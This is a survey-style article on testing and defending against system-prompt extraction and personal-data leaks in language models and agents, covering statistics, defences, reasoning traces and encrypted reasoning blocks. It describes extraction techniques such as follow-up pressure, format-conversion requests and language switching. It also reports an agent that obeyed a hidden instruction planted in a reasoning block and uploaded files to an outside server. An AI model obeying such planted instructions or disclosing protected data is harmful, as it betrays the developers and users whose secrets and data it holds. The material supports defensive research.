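Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's mistake will be reported as a leak. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, and a tester counts a secret as leaked if the judge flags any of 100 answers. Even if the application never leaks, she has a 63% chance of reporting a leak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in tests for harmful content, where false alarms accounted for much of the apparent success of an attack that makes many attempts. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers before declaring success. It also multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share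 of its alarms that are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed leaks.

The judges in that study performed close to chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. This probably overstates the problem for leak tests, because the labels covered only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals, and because a leak judge can compare the reply with a known secret. But the researchers also found that several judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so a second judge model is a poor substitute for checking a sample by hand.

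### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an assistant leaks with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The chance of seeing no leak in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true leak rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 attempts in a row without a leak only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound. After only 20 clean attempts, the upper bound is about 14%.

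If the leak rate is 0.2%, a test of 300 attempts has a 55% chance of finding no leak. A test of 1,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If a fix has reduced the retailer's leaks to one in a thousand conversations, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The 300 attempts might be ten questions asked 30 times each. If the assistant always answers a given question the same way, the tester has ten results instead of 300, and the upper bound on the share of such questions that cause a leak is 26%. Turns within a conversation aren't independent either, because they share the same context and an adaptive attacker chooses each message based on the last reply. The bound also applies only to the kind of message the tester tried, so a tester who sends 300 hostile messages learns little about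 ordinary questions on dishwashers.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained models to hold planted secrets and refuse requests for them, then ran every one of 4,096 prompts on each of 48 combinations of model and secret, with randomness switched off. Thirty combinations leaked at least once. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those thirty, mostly because 13 of them leaked on seven or fewer prompts. If only one prompt causes a leak, a tester needs to run 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

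Running the same prompts on the same model in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one combination. This supports the advice to test in the configuration the live application uses.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies instead report the share of goals achieved. If the goal is to learn the discount ceiling, a study may count it as achieved when any one of several hundred messages works.

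One paper reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. It selected the most promising of 392 responses per goal for the new method, but had only one response per goal for the older method. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. In a separate experiment on a Llama 2 model, repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with no attack technique, succeeded for 83% of the requests.

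The average rate can also hide how leaks are spread over questions. Two assistants could each leak in 2% of single attempts, one because it leaks 2% of the time on every question, and the other because it always leaks on two questions out of a hundred and never on the rest. If a tester asks each question 100 times and counts it as leaked if any attempt leaks, the first assistant scores about 87% and the second still scores 2%.

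Definitions of success differ just as much. *PSM* counts a leak when word overlap exceeds 0.9 or a judge model finds a paraphrase. *RAGLeak* (2026), which tests the extraction of retrieved documents, sets its word overlap threshold at 0.5. A reply with an overlap of 0.6 would count as a success in *RAGLeak* but a failure in *PSM*, unless the judge model found a paraphrase.

Using the same judge in both studies does not solve the problem, because it may make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the expected result of single attempts:

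reported rate = (share of real successes the judge detects × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it reports rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge detects 76% of successes on the first system and mistakes 16% of failures for successes, while the corresponding figures for the second system are 90% and 30%.

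They recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare like quantities, check that the test prompts represent the intended harm, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and method of attack. A published rate often cannot be corrected afterwards because the researchers did not keep detailed enough records. To compare the retailer's assistant before and after a fix, the tester should keep the questions, the number of attempts and the judge the same, and check a sample of answers from both runs by hand. She should also save every reply so that she can rescore them if the retailer changes its definition of a leak.

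## Experiments on hidden instructions and planted secrets

The term "prompt leaking" goes back to work on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished prompt leaking from goal hijacking, in which a user replaces the developer's task with another. They found that simple handwritten messages could achieve either.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) measured how often such attempts work on 11 models, including GPT-4. For seven of the openly available models, the attacks recovered between 43% and 74% of system prompts word for word, averaged over three collections of prompts. When approximate copies also counted, the range was 68% to 95%.

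Unlike those attempts, the experiment in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a user keeps trying to extract hidden text. Ten models answered questions from two documents on news, finance, law or medicine. Each model received 800 questions with an extraction attempt attached, and then a second attempt in the same conversation. The second message exploited sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user objects to its answer. A response counted as a leak if its word overlap with the instructions or the documents was at least 0.9. The average leak rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second, and GPT-4's rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

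Agarwal and colleagues also labelled 200 replies by hand. In this sample, about a third of the first-message leaks that their overlap rule flagged were false alarms, so the true first-message leak rate was probably below 17.7%. Only about 4% of the flagged second-message leaks were false alarms.

Newer models have since replaced all the models these three studies tested, so the leak rates they measured are a poor guide to current products. The jump in leak rate from the first message to the second is the more lasting result. A tester who stopped after one message would have rated GPT-4 as nearly safe.

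### One secret in 363 models

Nevan, a November 2026 study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, tried to extract one planted string from every model in a catalogue of 363. Of these, 296 reproduced it exactly, 50 did not, and 17 could not hold a text conversation. The string therefore leaked from 82% of the catalogue, or 86% of the models the researchers could test.

Most leaks took little effort. Techniques the researchers prepared before the run produced 234 of the 296 leaks. Techniques from the research literature added two, and the agent found another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. About nine in ten of the successful conversations contained only one message from the attacker.

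More than half of the leaks involved a switch to a language other than English, usually French. The researchers tried French first, so the models that leaked most easily did so before any other language was tried. The higher count for French therefore does not show that it works better than other languages.

The figure of eight in ten includes many small, old and specialised models. Several of the strongest models in the catalogue did not leak the secret, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Some of their recent predecessors did, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5. Later releases are not always safer, since GPT-5 did not leak the secret but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

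The study gives only limited evidence that the 50 models that did not leak are secure. In its last phase, a researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models, roughly 50 per model, which produced a single leak. Even if the conversations are independent, 50 without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues therefore claim only that these models withstood their attempts, not that they are secure.

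Nor do the results show how often each of the other models leaks, and they come from only one attacking agent and one secret.

### Requests for the instructions in another form

A model may refuse to state its instructions but agree to convert them into another format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested for this in April 2026 in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive items such as internal policies, and kept the 46 that none of the seven tested models leaked when asked directly, so the starting leak rate was zero.

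The researchers tested models including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B, but left out models that reason before answering. They checked that each model could produce a given format before requesting each system prompt in that format. A judge model counted a leak if the reply disclosed any part of the prompt, including a paraphrase or a fragment that would help someone reconstruct it. This definition is much broader than Nevan's.

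The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once, replacing a loose request for secrecy with explicit rules that override the user's formatting instructions. They repeated the test with the new prompts. The table shows averages of the published rates for 13 individual techniques, with each model weighted equally.

| Category of request | Leak rate, original prompts | Leak rate, rewritten prompts |
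|---|---|---|
| Character-level obfuscation | 28% | 8% |
| Structure-embedding wrappers | 68% | 28% |
| Symbolic and representation encodings | 10% | 2% |
| Logs and protocol embedding | 49% | 14% |

Models leaked far more when the requested format made the request look like an ordinary office or programming task than when it only disguised the letters. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the models treated the request as a harmless conversion task. If that is right, developers can't solve the problem by blocking a list of unusual encodings, because customers might legitimately want the formats that leak the most.

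The benefit of rewriting depended heavily on the model. Across all 13 techniques, the average leak rate fell from 48% to 5% for a Mistral model, but only from 50% to 41% for LLaMA 3 8B.

The paper's summary by category is hard to use. For three models, its figures are averages. For the other four, some figures are higher than the rate of any single technique in the category, so they cannot be averages. In those figures, a prompt probably counts as leaked if any of the techniques worked. The published rates for three models also correspond to totals of 29, 30 and 34 system prompts, although the paper reports 46.

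Another weakness is that the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks. People checked a random sample of its verdicts, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the model. The fall in leakage is large enough that a moderate error rate would not erase it, except perhaps for LLaMA 3 8B.

### Detecting a series of attempts

AdvGuard, the October 2026 detector by Nayan and colleagues, screens incoming messages in three stages:

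1. **A classifier scores each message by itself.** It blocks the message if the score suggests an attempt to obtain the system prompt.
2. **The detector links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session**, provided the two are similar enough. Ordinary questions tend to stay separate, while repeated rewordings of one request form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity.
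3. **A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those clusters.** This stage exists because a customer who edits a letter over several messages also produces a cluster.

The second and third stages start only when a cluster contains 30 messages.

The researchers mixed attack messages from four published methods with ordinary messages, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. PromptGuard, an existing detector that judges messages one at a time, caught only about 35% of the messages from one of the attacks. In three sets of multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the others.

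In a further test, two of the attack methods adapted to the replies of four protected models. Without a defence, the attacker's reconstruction contained the complete system prompt in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. With AdvGuard, the range was 1% to 9%.

These models were small and mostly old, including GPT-2 from 2019. The attacks could react to a refusal, but nobody had redesigned them to defeat AdvGuard specifically. Nasr and colleagues' retests of other defences suggest that such redesign matters a great deal.

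Nevan's results raise two more doubts about AdvGuard. Most of Nevan's successful conversations contained a single message, so only AdvGuard's first stage could have stopped them. That stage caught at least 95% of attack messages in one experiment but 69% in another. Also, all the messages in the AdvGuard tests were in English, whereas more than half of Nevan's leaks involved another language.

### What each defence gained and cost

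The table below lists the kinds of defence the studies tested and the leak rates they measured. The figures from Agarwal and colleagues are for the second message of a conversation. Those from Nayan and colleagues are averages over two attacks and four models, and count only complete copies of the prompt. The attacks, models and scoring differ between studies, so only rows from the same study and group of models are comparable.

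| Defence | Study | Leak rate without | Leak rate with | Wrongly blocked or degraded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the prompt secret, proprietary models | Agarwal and colleagues | 82% | 32% | No measurement |
| The same instruction, open models | Agarwal and colleagues | 93% | 97% | No measurement |
| Another model rewrites the user's message, proprietary models | Agarwal and colleagues | 82% | 50% | No measurement |
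| Reminders before and after the user's message | Nayan and colleagues | 89% | 69% | No measurement |
| Filter that removes prompt text from answers | Nayan and colleagues | 89% | 18% | No measurement |
| Statistical check that replaces suspicious answers (PromptKeeper) | Nayan and colleagues | 89% | 1% | No measurement |
| Obfuscated system prompt | Nayan and colleagues | 89% | 3% | No measurement |
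| Detection of suspicious messages (AdvGuard) | Nayan and colleagues | 89% | 2% | Up to 3.4% of ordinary messages |
| System prompt rewritten as explicit rules | Sahu and colleagues | 41% | 14% | No measurement |

The last column shows the main weakness of this evidence. A system that refuses every message would never leak, so it would have received a perfect score in most of these studies. Agarwal and colleagues did measure that rewriting the user's message added 58 tokens and some delay, but they did not check whether the rewritten question kept the user's meaning.

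Instructing a model to keep the secret is the easiest defence and the least dependable. The instruction helped the proprietary models of 2024 considerably but did not help the open models on the second message. All the models in Nevan had such an instruction, and most leaked anyway.

How effective the output filter appears depends on the scoring rule. The filter cut complete copies from 89% to 18%, but the text attackers recovered was still fairly close in meaning to the real prompt, with an average similarity of 0.49, where identical texts score 1. With AdvGuard, average similarity was 0.14.

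PromptKeeper leaked slightly fewer complete copies than AdvGuard. Unlike AdvGuard, it needs access to the model's answers and some control over how the model generates them, which a retailer that rents its model may not have.

AdvGuard's false alarms would be a bigger problem in a shop, where attacks are rare, than in the experiment, where one message in ten was an attack. When the third stage flags a message, AdvGuard also refuses the rest of the session, so a false alarm could cut off a shopper asking about a leaking dishwasher. The added delay is a smaller problem, averaging 33 milliseconds per message.

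Combining defences worked better than any single one in the 2024 study, though again not for every model. With all seven defences, second-message leakage fell to 5.3% for proprietary models but only to 59.8% for open ones. Leakage from Phi-3-mini, a small open model that the researchers tested separately, fell from 95.5% to 0.2%. Training the same model on more than 1,300 examples of extraction attempts, without the other defences, made no difference.

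Some defences increased leakage. Marking the sections of the prompt with tags increased it slightly, and adding worked examples increased it on the first message because the examples themselves leaked. A developer who copies a defence from a paper therefore has to test it again on her own model.

### What a planted secret can stand for

Planting a secret lets researchers determine whether a model disclosed it, without having to interpret the wording or trust a judge model. They can also give hundreds of models the same secret and the same instruction to protect it. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a leak shows that the model prioritized a user's request over its developer's instruction at least once.

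The harm from a leaked string depends on what the string is for. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues illustrate this by labelling the same string in turn as an unexplained code, a key to a paid service, the password to a customer database, and patient records. Exposing an unexplained code harms nobody, but exposing the password could give someone access to the database. Nevan tested only the unexplained code, so its result may overstate how readily models reveal secrets that look valuable.

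Testing with a random string may also understate leakage, since such a string can leak in fewer ways than a business rule. A shopper could discover the retailer's discount ceiling by haggling until the offers stop rising, without any marker appearing in the conversation. Exact matching also misses information revealed by refusals. In a small additional test, two of three models refused more often when a message contained a fragment of the secret.

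The artificial setting also leaves out most of a real application. Nevan's models had no tools, retrieved documents or output filters. There is some evidence that results carry over. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite Tensor Trust, an online game with protected secrets, whose players found attacks that also worked on deployed applications. But this is better evidence that attack methods carry over than that leak rates do, because adding one line to a system prompt can change the leak rate.

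*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) proposes measuring harm more directly, by how much an extracted prompt helps an attacker with the next attack. In the retailer example, the test would compare the discounts obtained by a shopper who has read the leaked instructions and one who has not.

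## Experiments on personal data in reasoning traces and agents' answers

Leaks of personal data are harder to test for than leaks of a planted secret. A model should never reveal the secret, but it often needs some personal data for its task, such as a shopper's address to arrange a collection. Researchers give a model private data along with a task and check whether it repeats anything the task does not require. Many rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Under this theory, a patient's medication history may go to a doctor but not to a travel website.

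When a model reasons before it answers, the researchers also have to check whether the data appears in the answer, the reasoning trace, or both.

### Real data where placeholders should be

This line of work began in June 2025, when *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) compared leaks in reasoning traces with leaks in answers. The study used 20 fictional user profiles, each with 26 items such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. In each of the 4,160 test cases, the model received a whole profile and a question about one item. It had to share the item if the situation called for it and refuse otherwise. A detector based on GPT-4o-mini then searched the trace and the answer separately. The researchers also ran models as agents on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab websites. All 13 models had public weights, because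 many commercial services do not return the raw trace.

The instructions required placeholders instead of real values in the reasoning, but the eight reasoning models rarely used them. Depending on the model, placeholders appeared in 0.2% to 5.4% of traces. At least one real item appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, with six of the eight models between 49% and 55%.

Green and colleagues labelled 100 leaking traces by hand. In about three quarters of the labels, the model had recalled one item. When asked about the user's age, for example, the model wrote down the age before deciding whether to share it. The test makes this more likely because every question names an item. Nobody asks the retailer's assistant about the staff note, so the note might appear in its reasoning less often.

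Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* that newer models still repeat personal data in their reasoning. He put the records of three fictional people into each system prompt, with a rule that the model could disclose data only to the person it concerned. Across four families of open models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected data only in the reasoning. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data, so the wording of the test questions cannot explain all the leaks. Leakage varied greatly between model families, and the larger Gemma 4 model exposed a record in only 3% of replies, counting both the reasoning and the answer.

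### How reasoning slips into answers

Some models start reasoning again inside their answers. In an example from Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder for the user's age in its reasoning and refused to disclose the age, but then resumed reasoning in the answer and wrote the real age there. Reasoning appeared in 5.55% of answers on average and in 26.4% for the worst model, s1. The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases that typically open a trace, so they may have counted some answers that merely began the same way.

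An attacker can also make a model reveal its reasoning in its answer. In a simple prompt injection test, in 24.7% of cases on average, extracting the reasoning trace revealed at least one item that extracting the system prompt had not. The test used open models, so it does not show that outsiders can recover reasoning that a provider hides.

Most leaks in answers had causes other than spilled reasoning. The researchers also labelled 100 leaking answers, and about 40% of the labels described a model misjudging what the situation required. In 16%, the model justified sharing an item by ranking it as less sensitive than others, and in 11% it assumed that whoever asked was trustworthy. Only 9% described spilled reasoning, so cleaning up every trace would still leave most of the leaking answers.

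A trace can also leak later in the conversation if the application keeps it in the context. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing the protected record after the first turn, so that only the earlier reasoning still contained it. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 second turns and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. If the retailer deleted the staff note, an old trace in the context could still contain it.

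### What a larger reasoning budget does

A reasoning budget is the number of tokens that a model may spend on its trace. Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for longer by raising this budget in steps from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 percentage points on average, but the answers revealed less, and their privacy score rose by 9.85 points. Two of the models also withheld more of the data they should have shared, with losses of 7.8 and 3.5 points, while the third stayed roughly level. Longer reasoning made the models more cautious in general, without making them much better at telling which data to share.

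Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, included commercial models. They tested Claude Opus, o3, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral on 11 kinds of personal data, which they sorted by risk:

- **Mild:** name, sex, job title and company name.
- **Medium:** date of birth, phone number, personal email address, and two kinds of network address (IP and MAC).
- **High:** credit card number and social security number.

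The researchers placed a fictional piece of personal data in the prompt and then asked the model for it, under a policy against repeating such data. They did this 100 times for each model and kind of data. The models leaked the data in 52.3% of runs when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, they protected the most sensitive data better, leaking high-risk items in 55.0% of runs and mild items in 98.3%.

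These rates are weak evidence of how often a model volunteers personal data, because the user had supplied the data and then asked for it outright. The increase also may not come entirely from reasoning, since the step-by-step request asked for a structured output format as well. Sahu and colleagues' work on system prompts suggests that a change of format alone can increase leakage.

Ahrend and colleagues then varied the reasoning budget from zero to 1,035 tokens. Most models leaked more as soon as they could reason at all, and then their leak rates levelled off. The exception was o3, whose leak rate rose from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035. Its replies often broke off at small budgets, so part of that rise may simply be due to having room to finish. The researchers left out Claude Opus because its smallest permitted budget was 1,024 tokens.

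The plateau is consistent with the steady rise in the 2025 experiment. Each prompt from Ahrend and colleagues contained a single item, which a model can leak only once, whereas the earlier profiles had 26 items, so a longer trace could leak more of them.

### Conclusions drawn from several tools

In those experiments, the private data was already in the context, but an agent can also infer something private from facts that reveal little on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes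 to the manager.

The researchers built 1,000 cases of this type. In each, two to five tool results together supported a sensitive conclusion that the task did not require and that no single result supported alone. The model chose from six tools based on their descriptions, then wrote its answer from stored results. One judge model decided whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. A second model reviewed those decisions.

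The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a later revision tests newer models. With reasoning off, the six models in the revision completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

Qiao and colleagues then switched reasoning on for the four models that returned reasoning text: Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked through all 1,000 cases, which gave 4,000 trace-answer pairs.

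| | Answer leaks | Answer does not leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace leaks | 2,855 | 440 | 3,295 |
| Trace does not leak | 402 | 303 | 705 |
| Total | 3,257 | 743 | 4,000 |

The conclusion leaked in 3,697 cases: 2,855 in both the trace and the answer, 440 in the trace only, and 402 in the answer only. A tester who read only the answers would therefore miss about 12% of the leaks, and one who read only the traces would miss about 11%. In the answer-only cases, perhaps the model sometimes reached the conclusion only while writing its answer, or the provider returned incomplete reasoning text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked the conclusion in 90.4% of traces and 79.3% of answers, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked it in 67.7% of traces and 80.8% of answers.

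The 12% is a rough figure. Human reviewers checked 30% of the benchmark and agreed with the judge on 90.3% of decisions about completion and leakage. If a case leaked in both channels and the judge misses one of the leaks, the case moves into one of the two smaller groups, so an error rate near 10% could change those groups considerably. The researchers also built every case to contain a tempting conclusion, and they warn against treating the results as rates for deployed assistants.

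The gap can be much wider in systems where several models work together. In the AgentLeak benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues found 2,076 runs in which the final answer was clean but a message between models or their shared memory contained a leak. These were about 60% of all runs with leaks.

### Why the two channels can move apart

The four models in the tool study leaked in 89.4% of answers with reasoning off and 81.4% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the rate rises to 92.4% of cases when leaks in the trace also count. Qiao and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model combine fragments, which puts the sensitive conclusion into the trace, but also gives the model a chance to identify that conclusion as inappropriate for the answer.

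Their tests of privacy instructions support the second part of this explanation. An instruction to include only what the task required reduced the share of answers that leaked from 81.4% to 69.8% with reasoning on, but only from 89.4% to 87.1% with reasoning off. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports fewer leaks when models are prompted to reason about what is appropriate to share, though they become somewhat less helpful.

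The effect of reasoning on leaks depends on how a model uses the personal data while it reasons. Otroshi Shahreza found that some models compared the logged-in user with the person making the request, and these models refused more often. Others used the record to work out the requested value, and so became better at disclosing it. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of answers that leaked data from 55% to 42% for Qwen3 8B, but 65% of its replies then leaked data in either the reasoning trace or the answer. For Apertus 8B, the share of leaking answers rose from 69% to 79%.

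A model's reasoning can make even its refusals reveal personal information. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing, so a user who knew the pattern could learn something from the refusal, even though it contained no personal details for a filter to remove.

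Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not make answers more discreet. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents converse about everyday tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, and counted what one agent told the other. The reasoning version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model disclosed 2.2% of the attributes it should have withheld, compared with 1.8% for the version without reasoning. For a smaller Qwen3 model, the figures were 4.0% and 3.6%. These differences are small, and both reasoning versions also shared more of the information the task needed. Across the study, models that did more complete work also tended to leak more.

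An agent can also appear to protect personal data because it did not finish its task. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.4 neither finished the task nor leaked data in 50.4% of scenarios. Kimi-K2.6 failed to finish but still leaked data in 22.2% of its scenarios. Unfinished tasks do not explain the lower leakage in the tool study, where the four models completed about 98% of tasks with or without reasoning.

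### Taking personal data out of the reasoning

The most direct defence is to edit the trace before the model writes its answer. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, had a detector replace every private item with a placeholder, and let the model answer from the edited trace. The share of appropriate items that the models disclosed fell by 8.13 percentage points on average, while the privacy of their answers rose by only 3.13 points. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, gained no privacy because they took the data from the original prompt instead of the trace.

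In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six models on two benchmarks. Usefulness fell in 8 of the 12 combinations. Five of the six models lost between 5 and 11 points when they had to check a password before releasing information, but in ordinary conversations no model lost more than 0.04 on a five-point scale.

Placeholders harm reasoning most when it depends on the exact value. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) documents this for anonymised inputs. In one example, a model got a question about solar eclipses wrong after a tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations. The retailer's assistant could reason about a return without the shopper's name, but it could not apply the 45-day rule without the purchase date.

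An automatic editor also has to find the personal data. Ahrend and colleagues compared five filters on the output of their six models. The risk-weighted score in the table combines the share of leaks a filter caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. It gives a card number nine times the weight of a name.

| Filter | Share of leaks caught | Risk-weighted score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
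| Pattern rules, such as "@" for an email address | 41% | 0.63 |
| Small text classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar details | 56% | 0.84 |
| Judge model: o4-mini | 49% | 0.68 |
| Judge model: Claude Opus | 85% | 0.74 |

On average, Claude Opus caught the most leaks, though GLiNER2 did better on the most dangerous ones. But on DeepSeek-R1's output, Claude Opus's score fell to 0.26, and the best filter was the set of pattern rules, at 0.64.

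Training can teach a model to leave personal data out of its reasoning. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, trained five open models on 350 examples of reasoning without private details. For Phi-4, personal data fell from 12% of the trace to about 1%, and no model lost more than 3.3 points out of 100 in usefulness. The reported reduction for QwQ-32B is larger than its starting rate, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

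The researchers also tried a long prompt that listed the kinds of data to avoid. A judge model gave all five models better privacy scores with this prompt, but a direct count showed that two of them repeated slightly more personal data than before. This difference may be why the researchers are more optimistic about prompting than Green and colleagues or Otroshi Shahreza.

Puerto and colleagues trained models to follow instructions about the format and style of their reasoning, on the theory that a model which obeys those will also obey an instruction about privacy. The training examples had no privacy content. On the password test, the privacy score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 41% to 93%, but its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%. The smallest model became less private. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning, partly because it might make reasoning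 less useful for monitoring a model's behaviour.

*SALT* (2025) presents a method that reduced leakage in the reasoning of three open models without retraining them. The method adjusts a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. Like retraining, this requires access to the model itself.

### When nobody reads the trace

It is debatable whether a leak harms anyone if it stays in the trace. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between exposure, leakage and harm. Data is exposed when an agent processes it internally, which is often necessary. It leaks when it crosses a boundary without authorisation, for example into a log. Harm follows when someone unauthorised obtains or exploits it. By these definitions, data in a trace that the software discards immediately is only exposed.

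There is a good argument for not counting such cases as failures. A model has to process the staff note to decide whether to share it, and the note was in the context before the model wrote anything. If the retailer's log already stores the full context, a trace that quotes the note adds a second copy to the same log. The percentages of traces that leak therefore shouldn't be read as percentages of people harmed.

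That argument does not apply to conclusions the model reaches by itself. The employee's assistant had four harmless records, none of which stated that she was looking for another job. Once the trace states it, anyone who can read the trace can learn it without combining the records. This makes the 440 trace-only cases in the tool study more worrying than a trace that repeats a phone number from the prompt.

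It is also hard to be sure that nobody will read a trace, because traces commonly end up in logs, developers' dashboards and analytics systems, as Das and colleagues point out. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive data in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logged reasoning in 85% of scenarios, and in the data it sent to outside tools in 74%. The harm depends on who has access. A trace that mentions the shopper's refund disputes reveals nothing new if only staff who may already read her file can open the log. But if the retailer sends its logs to an outside analytics company, strangers can read about the disputes even though the assistant never mentioned them in an answer.

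## Tests of whether withheld reasoning stays withheld

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that they had recovered a model's reasoning from encrypted blocks using ordinary customer access. Encryption should solve part of the problem with logs. If the retailer's log contains only encrypted blocks, an outside analytics company should see unreadable characters where the model considered the shopper's refund disputes. Since that report, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own measurements of how well they keep reasoning hidden.

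### Genuine blocks in the wrong hands

Panfilov and colleagues recovered encrypted reasoning without obtaining a key or altering a block, because the providers would decrypt a genuine block no matter who sent it. When they tested the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026, a block from one conversation also worked in other conversations, in other customers' accounts and, in most cases, with other models from the same provider.

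The authentication code in each block ruled out tampering but did not tie the reasoning to a customer, a conversation or a model, so a genuine block could be accepted from someone it was not issued to.

The loose design let blocks keep working when customers switched to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation or deleted old messages to save space. But providers could have been stricter, since one recent Anthropic model produced blocks that none of the company's other models accepted.

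The researchers describe four kinds of abuse. A competitor could collect reasoning to train its own model, with 10,000 traces costing an estimated $720 to recover. A stranger could read secrets in logs that other people had published. A user could recover harmful information that a model had considered but left out of its answer. An attacker could hide an instruction in a block and share the session, so that anyone who resumed it would pass the instruction to the model without being able to read it.

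The researchers demonstrated the hidden instruction by adding such a block to the log of a long research task. The agent that continued the task followed the instruction and uploaded a file to an outside server after every change. A few demonstrations of this kind show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

### Checking recovered text without the original

Panfilov and colleagues had no copy of the hidden traces to compare with the text they recovered, so they used billing data, which gives the number of tokens in each trace. They had models solve 120 competitive programming problems, recovered the reasoning, and counted the tokens in the recovered text using the same model that had produced the trace. Their count was close to the number in the billing data for most problems on every model they tested.

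A close match in length makes it unlikely that the recovered text was a short summary or broke off halfway, but it can't show that the words were right. A password with one wrong digit is about as long as the correct one, and a repeated passage can make up for a missing one. The check also assumes that the provider's count is exact. Programming problems may be a poor guide to the agent logs that the researchers examined later, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token.

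The recovered text was more detailed than the summaries the providers returned, which gives some support. An earlier experiment by the cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*), described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), also showed that a model can read a block from someone else's conversation. A model reasoned about a social security number in one account. When Green sent the block to a new session in another account, the number appeared in the answer without his asking for it. Information in a block can therefore resurface elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone can recover a whole trace word for word.

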